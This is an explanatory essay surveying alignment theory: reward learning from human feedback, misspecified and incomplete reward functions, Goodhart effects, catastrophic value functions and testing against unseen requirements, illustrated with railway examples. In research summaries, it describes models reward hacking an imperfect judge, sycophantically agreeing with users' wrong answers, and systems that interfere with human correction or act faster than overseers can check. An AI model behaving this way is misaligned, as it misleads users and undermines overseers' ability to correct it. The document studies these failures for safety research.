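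Some decisions affect everyone at once, so a system can't tailor them to each person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, ask what conditions a single reward function for such decisions should satisfy. *Pareto optimality* requires it to rank A above B if everyone prefers A to B. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires it to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of options, if such a ranking exists and a weighted sum of the features can produce it.

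They prove that the standard way of fitting a Bradley–Terry model can violate both conditions when the reward function is a weighted sum of features. This can happen even if each person's ranking comes from a weighted sum of those features and the learner sees everyone's complete ranking.

The proof begins with three options that show how unanimous preferences can disappear. Suppose trains A and B are quiet and C is noisy. A leaves two hours before C, and B leaves one hour before C. Everyone values quiet at 1 unit. For 60% of travellers, each hour earlier is worth 1 unit, so they rank the trains A, B, C. For the other 40%, each hour earlier is worth −2 units, so they rank them C, B, A.

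Choices between each pair of trains split 60 to 40 in favour of the earlier one. The Bradley–Terry model fits best when the reward gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. The first gap is the value of one hour and the second is the value of one hour plus quiet, so they can be equal only if quiet has no value. The fitted weights are about 0.27 per hour earlier and 0 for quiet, although everyone wants a quiet train.

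Suppose the software must choose between C and a new quiet train, D, that leaves six minutes later. Travellers who like early trains value D 0.9 units more than C, and the others value it 1.2 units more. Everyone prefers D, but the fitted reward function ranks C slightly higher. In this example, comparisons between C and D would have corrected the error. Ge and colleagues add more options to their version to prove that the problem can remain even when people have ranked every option.

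Restricting rewards to a weighted sum of features causes the violation of Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues cite earlier research that found a Bradley–Terry model satisfies Pareto optimality when it can give every option its own reward. The restriction makes values learnable from limited data, but it can make the result worse for everyone when people disagree.

Every rule that considers only which option the majority prefers in each pair also violates Pareto optimality in some cases. Ge and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies both conditions by adding a requirement to respect unanimous preferences to the Copeland method, which scores options by how many others they beat in majority votes. Under this rule, a single reward function can respect agreement and coherent majorities, but a minority that disagrees with the majority on every question may still lose every time.

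### Counting features on unfamiliar cases

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes a test of whether values have few dimensions. If they do, a learner's accuracy should level off early, perhaps after about 150 comparisons for ten dimensions. But with the three travellers, accuracy would level off once the learner knew how they traded fare against duration, however many features they cared about, because it could learn nothing more from those questions.

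A better test would increase the number of features instead of the number of comparisons, and measure accuracy on cases chosen to be unfamiliar. Researchers could collect judgments in 20 areas of life, such as medicine, family obligations, war and the treatment of animals. People who expect a short list of features to fail should write the cases, so that the options vary in ways its designers did not anticipate. The researchers would find the features that predict judgments in the first few areas, then test whether those features predict new participants' judgments in the next area.

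If the old features predicted the new judgments less well than people's own repeated answers did, the researchers would add features until accuracy on held-out cases stopped improving. They would record how many they had added and move on to another area. The important result would be how this number changed from area to area, because a list that is short within each area could still become long overall. *From Weights to Words* (2026), for example, uses 15 dimensions for preferences among wines and a separate list of 15 for responses from language models.

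If the first five areas required 12 features and the other 15 required no new ones, that would be strong evidence that a few shared features account for what people value. If each of those 15 areas required two new features instead, the list would reach 42, and a designer should expect the next unfamiliar situation to require more. Accuracy might also level off well below the consistency of people's own answers. The researchers could then fit a neural network to the same features, as in the Moral Machine studies, to find out whether the list was missing a feature or whether adding up separate features was the mistake.

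## What a guarantee is worth when its assumption is only nearly true

The evidence suggests that people are fairly consistent and partly predictable from a short list of features, so the assumptions behind the proofs are at best nearly true. How much this weakens a guarantee depends on the kind of error. If the learned reward is within ε of the true one for every option, as with the grid of rated trains, the learner's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best option. *MMLA* (2026), a paper on a learning architecture, proves this by noting that the learner can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. A small average error does not guarantee a small loss. In the earlier timetable, one badly overrated train was enough to mislead the learner.

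### A reward class that just misses the truth

Suppose no function in the reward class is exactly right, but the best one has a mean squared error of only ε on the reference policy's outputs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove that for any learner and any amount of data, there is a case in which the expected regret is at least of the order of

√(C × ε),

where C is the coverage coefficient. Earlier bounds of this form concerned errors in a reward that someone had already learned. This one applies even to a learner that uses the data as well as possible.

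Suppose the app proposes an unusual train 1% of the time on every route, so C is 100. On half the routes, the unusual train is worth 0.14 more or 0.14 less than the usual one, but every function in the class assigns the two the same value. The mean squared error is then about 0.0001, so the typical error is about 0.01. With so many routes that the learner has hardly any data on each, it can only guess which train to book. Averaged over the possible cases, it loses about 0.035 per booking, several times the typical error. More data on the same routes would help, but in the cases the proof uses, the number of routes grows with the data.

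The loss depends on both what the class gets wrong and by how much. Suppose the traveller rates every train 0.75 higher on holidays than on working days, and always rates the fast train 0.125 higher than the slow one. The software doesn't record which days are holidays. The fast train accounts for a quarter of her ratings on holidays and three-quarters on working days, so the fast train averages 0.31 and the slow train 0.56. A learner that fits her ratings directly can conclude that the slow train is better, and more ratings only make it more confident. A learner that fits the difference between two ratings from the same day gets the right answer, because the holiday effect cancels out. Lee and colleagues use a case with these numbers to prove that the two methods can differ in this way.

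### How optimisation finds the errors

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyses a language model that rarely produces bad outputs and a judge that overrates them. Suppose the model produces bad outputs 0.1% of the time. Good outputs are worth 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge gives bad ones +1. The judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. Training on the judge's scores with a KL penalty of β = 0.2 raises the rate of bad outputs to 13%, and a weaker penalty of β = 0.1 raises it to 96%.

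They found the same pattern with a real model that answered trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer. The model could give either the correct answer or the user's. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising for its score raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

The same paper also proves a positive result. Let regret be the shortfall from the best policy under the same KL penalty, with the penalty included. In the notation used here, it is at most

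(1/2β) × coverage × variance of the judge's error.

Coverage here is the largest factor by which the trained policy, the ideal policy or any policy between them favours an output compared with the sample that people labelled. The bound contains the squared error rather than its square root, so halving the typical error cuts the bound by a factor of four. But a weak penalty loosens the bound, and coverage can be very large if the labelled sample rarely includes the outputs that training will favour.

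Developers can improve coverage by choosing which outputs people label. Dandapanthula and colleagues sample from the policy produced by optimising for the flawed judge, with extra weight on the policy's less common outputs. In the trivia task, 256 labels chosen this way reduced the error rate to 2.1%, while 256 labels on the original model's outputs left it above 33%. In a second task, models wrote medical notes from doctor-patient conversations. With eight labelled notes chosen by the new method, 1.0% of the resulting notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 19.8% when the labelled notes came from the original model. Another language model judged the notes in place of doctors. The method also assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's, which developers usually can't verify.

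Optimising an imperfect reward is not always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a "benign" case in which the learned reward no longer tracks the true one among the highest-scoring options, but the true reward still rises as optimisation continues.

### Leaving a feature out

A reward function can also be wrong because it omits something that people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a world with L features. The person's true reward rises with each feature, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives an AI system a reward function that depends on only some of the features, and the system keeps changing the world to increase it. The system can gain by reducing an omitted feature whenever that frees resources for an included one. If the process settles down, every omitted feature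 ends at its lowest possible level.

That outcome is not always bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when it is by considering the set of feasible states with a true reward of at least u. If this set is bounded for every u, and an unmentioned feature can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete reward function eventually pushes the true reward down to u or below, however low u is. If the set is unbounded for some u, at least one incomplete reward function can be optimised without this effect. The set is bounded when going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or has a true reward below u, as typically happens when each feature has diminishing returns.

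Suppose a railway divides a fixed budget between punctuality, x, and safety, y. Both are measured from an even split, so x + y can be at most 0. The true value is

−2^(−x) − 2^(−y),

so the harm from neglecting either feature doubles with each unit lost. The railway starts with too little punctuality, and its manager tells an AI system to maximise punctuality alone.

| Punctuality x | Safety y | True value |
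|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | −8.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.1 |
| 6 | −6 | −64 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |

The instruction works well at first, but the whole gain is gone by x = 3, and after that the losses grow without limit. If a law kept safety from falling below −3, the railway would end up no worse than it started. The example depends on diminishing returns, because if the true value were 2x + y, every unit moved from safety to punctuality would add 1, and leaving out safety would do no harm.

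Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three remedies work under certain conditions. One makes the system hold every unmentioned feature at its current level, so any gain in the stated reward is a real gain. The railway's budget is already fully used, so under this remedy its system could not do anything. In general, the designer would also have to prevent the system from affecting a large and partly unknown set of features.

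Another remedy is for people to keep updating the reward function. At each check, the person names the features that currently add the most value per unit of resources, or switches the system off. The railway manager would name punctuality until x reached 0 and then switch the system off. This guarantees improvement if the system never wastes resources and changes the world only a little between checks. If the manager checked only after six units of change, the system would go from x = −3 to x = 3 and leave the manager no better off. If the system could also waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case would be to switch it off immediately.

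Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each check, the person names the features that add the most and the least value per unit of resources, and the system holds everything else fixed. The world then converges to the best feasible state if returns don't increase and a mixture of two feasible states is also feasible. Both remedies that involve updating require the person to know how much every feature currently matters, including those missing from the reward function, and require the system not to interfere with the person's changes.

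### When a catastrophic value function passes the test

Including every feature in the reward function may not be enough either. Suppose neither punctuality nor safety can fall below −6, and the manager tells the system to maximise 2x + y, which includes both features. The system still goes to x = 6 and y = −6, where the true value is −64.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such errors in general. In the paper's setting, researchers train an AI system until its value function is provably close to the human one in some respect, then let it optimise the world. A value function is *catastrophic* if optimising it ever harder drives the true value to its minimum, whatever the method of optimisation. It is *η-catastrophic* if the true value ends up at η or below. The paper gives exact conditions under which such a function can pass three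 kinds of test.

| What the test guarantees | When a catastrophic value function can pass |
|---|---|
| The two functions disagree on at most a fraction β of a finite number of states | β is at least (P + 1) / (number of states), where P is the number of states that people consider perfect |
| In a continuous world, they differ by more than α with probability below β | Always, for any α and β above zero |
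| Both rise with every feature that people care about | An η-catastrophic one can pass if people value some efficient state at η or less |

In the finite case, values range from 0 to 1. If people consider no state perfect, one mistake can be catastrophic, because the system may give the worst state a value of 1. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI system that controls railway switches and gives the highest value to the setting that makes two trains crash. With 20 two-way switches there are about a million settings, so the test would have to rule out a disagreement rate of one in a million. Perfect states make the test easier, because a catastrophic function has to undervalue all of them. If 10,000 settings were perfect, any disagreement rate below about 0.95% would be safe, assuming people assign at least three different values.

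In the continuous case, the catastrophic function has a narrow spike at the worst state. Random tests almost never hit the spike if it is thin enough, but smoothness limits how thin it can be. If both functions are Lipschitz with L = 1 and α is 0.1, they must differ by more than α everywhere within 0.45 of the worst state. With two features and evenly spread test cases, a test with β below 20% therefore rules out catastrophic functions. With 20 features, β has to be below about one in nine million, so the number of tests needed again grows exponentially with the number of features, as it did with the grid.

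In the last case, a state is efficient if no feature can rise without another falling. The railway's efficient states include x = 6, y = −6, so the test accepts a value function that leads there. This theorem applies only if the feasible states are bounded.

### Limited optimisation, uncertainty and correction

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that catastrophic value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The thin spike is an unnatural function, and training may favour simpler ones. To calculate how likely a catastrophe is, researchers would need to know how often training produces each value function.

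Someone who thinks approximate learning is enough can also point out that the theorems assume unlimited optimisation. Other results cover limited optimisation, including the quantilizer's limit on hidden costs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove another, which they call Goldilocks' law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. It concerns the policies that would be best for someone who knew nothing about either the environment or the person's values. If some of these are in fact better than others, then even a tiny amount of information about the true reward allows an improvement. Some reward function containing no more than that information, optimised to some level, does better on average than any uninformed policy. The theorem doesn't specify that level or the size of the improvement.

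The same paper explains why more optimisation could be dangerous. Let V be the average true reward that counts as safe, and let q be roughly what a highly capable agent would achieve by optimising an unrelated reward function. Let a be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that such an agent could bring about any particular outcome. To be safe, a reward function must contain at least

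(1/a) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true one. With V = 0.5, q = 0.01 and a equal to one in a million, this is about 2.3 million bits. With a equal to one in a billion, it is 2.3 billion.

This theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes with identical values, but the groups must still be unrelated to one another. The bound therefore describes values with almost no structure, and it does not apply when an assumption such as "values depend on a short list of features" is nearly true.

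A learner can also protect people by staying uncertain. The pessimistic learner that marks down poorly understood trains has a proof, but its uncertainty covers only the reward functions in its class. If the class omits safety, the learner's pessimism doesn't cover it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) replaces the class with every reward function that has a given correlation with the learned one under the reference policy, and trains for the worst of them. The worst case is arbitrarily bad in situations that the reference policy never reaches, so this training strongly discourages the system from entering them. The designer still has to know the correlation.

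Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about regular updates also shows that people can correct a system as it goes, provided the system is efficient, slow and willing to accept changes. The theorem doesn't cover a system that acts faster than people can check its work.

### Testing on requirements the system has not seen

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a way to check a system without writing down a single reward function. It represents what people want as a large collection of *requirements*, each with a loss function that scores failures from 0 to 1, a source of test cases, and a maximum acceptable average loss. For example, the traveller might require that her software miss at most 5% of tight connections.

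A system earns no credit for doing better than a requirement's threshold, so it cannot make up for failing one requirement by exceeding another. Developers can also write a requirement whose test cases are all rare. A self-driving car that drives well on ordinary roads but hits unusual obstacles may have a low average error, yet it will fail a requirement tested only on such obstacles.

*Aligned-PAC learning* treats requirements as ordinary PAC learning treats questions. Requirements come from a probability distribution, developers train the system on some of them, and the theory asks whether its success extends to the rest. If a system's average loss on a requirement is r and the threshold is τ, its penalty is

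(r − τ)² if r is above τ, and 0 otherwise.

A system's *misalignment gap* is its average penalty over the whole distribution minus its average penalty over the training requirements. The system does well overall if both the gap and its average penalty over the training requirements are small.

To estimate the gap, a tester draws N fresh requirements, tests the system on k new examples of each, and averages the penalties. The tester does the same for N random draws from the training requirements and subtracts the second average from the first. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the estimate is within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

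N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε,

both rounded up. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 3,506 and k is 10. The tester therefore needs 3,506 fresh requirements and as many assessments of training requirements, with ten examples for each, or 70,120 examples altogether.

N must be large because the sampled requirements may be unusually easy or hard. The ten examples limit a bias that averaging over more requirements can't remove. A system that exactly meets a threshold of 0.5 has a true penalty of zero, but its measured loss on a small sample will sometimes exceed 0.5 by chance. If each example is a simple pass or fail, the average measured penalty is 1/(8k), or 0.0125 with ten examples.

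An error of 0.1 in the gap is larger than it sounds, because penalties are squared. An average penalty of 0.1 could mean that the system completely fails one requirement in ten, or exceeds every threshold by 0.32. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises N to about 350,000 and k to 100. With many quick assessments and a few thorough ones, the total number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, apart from constant factors.

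A pass-or-fail test needs fewer examples. It can use 60 fresh requirements with 35 examples of each, or 2,100 in total. A system that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 10% of all requirements then has at most a 5% chance of passing all 60. However, a system close to its thresholds may fail by bad luck.

These results apply to a finished system. If developers use the test results to improve it, they need new requirements for the next test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method that satisfies every training requirement, assuming that a single policy can meet almost all requirements by a margin and that ordinary training reliably finds good policies. For 1,000 requirements, a net margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their bound is about 32,000 rounds of training. It remains an open question how many training requirements a system needs before it will also satisfy unseen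 ones.

The validation theorem assumes nothing about the form of a person's values, but it requires the tester to draw requirements independently from one fixed distribution that represents what people want. The distribution's probabilities also determine how much each requirement counts. Suppose one requirement in a thousand concerns a fatal error, and the system fails all of those completely. A test with 3,506 requirements will probably include at least one, but these failures add only about 0.001 to the average penalty. The developers can give more weight only to the fatal errors they have thought of.

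Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could write the requirements and look for missing ones, though it might overlook the same things as the system under test. If neither the developers nor the AI system considers how train companies treat their staff, software that ignores this can pass every test, no matter how many requirements the tester draws.
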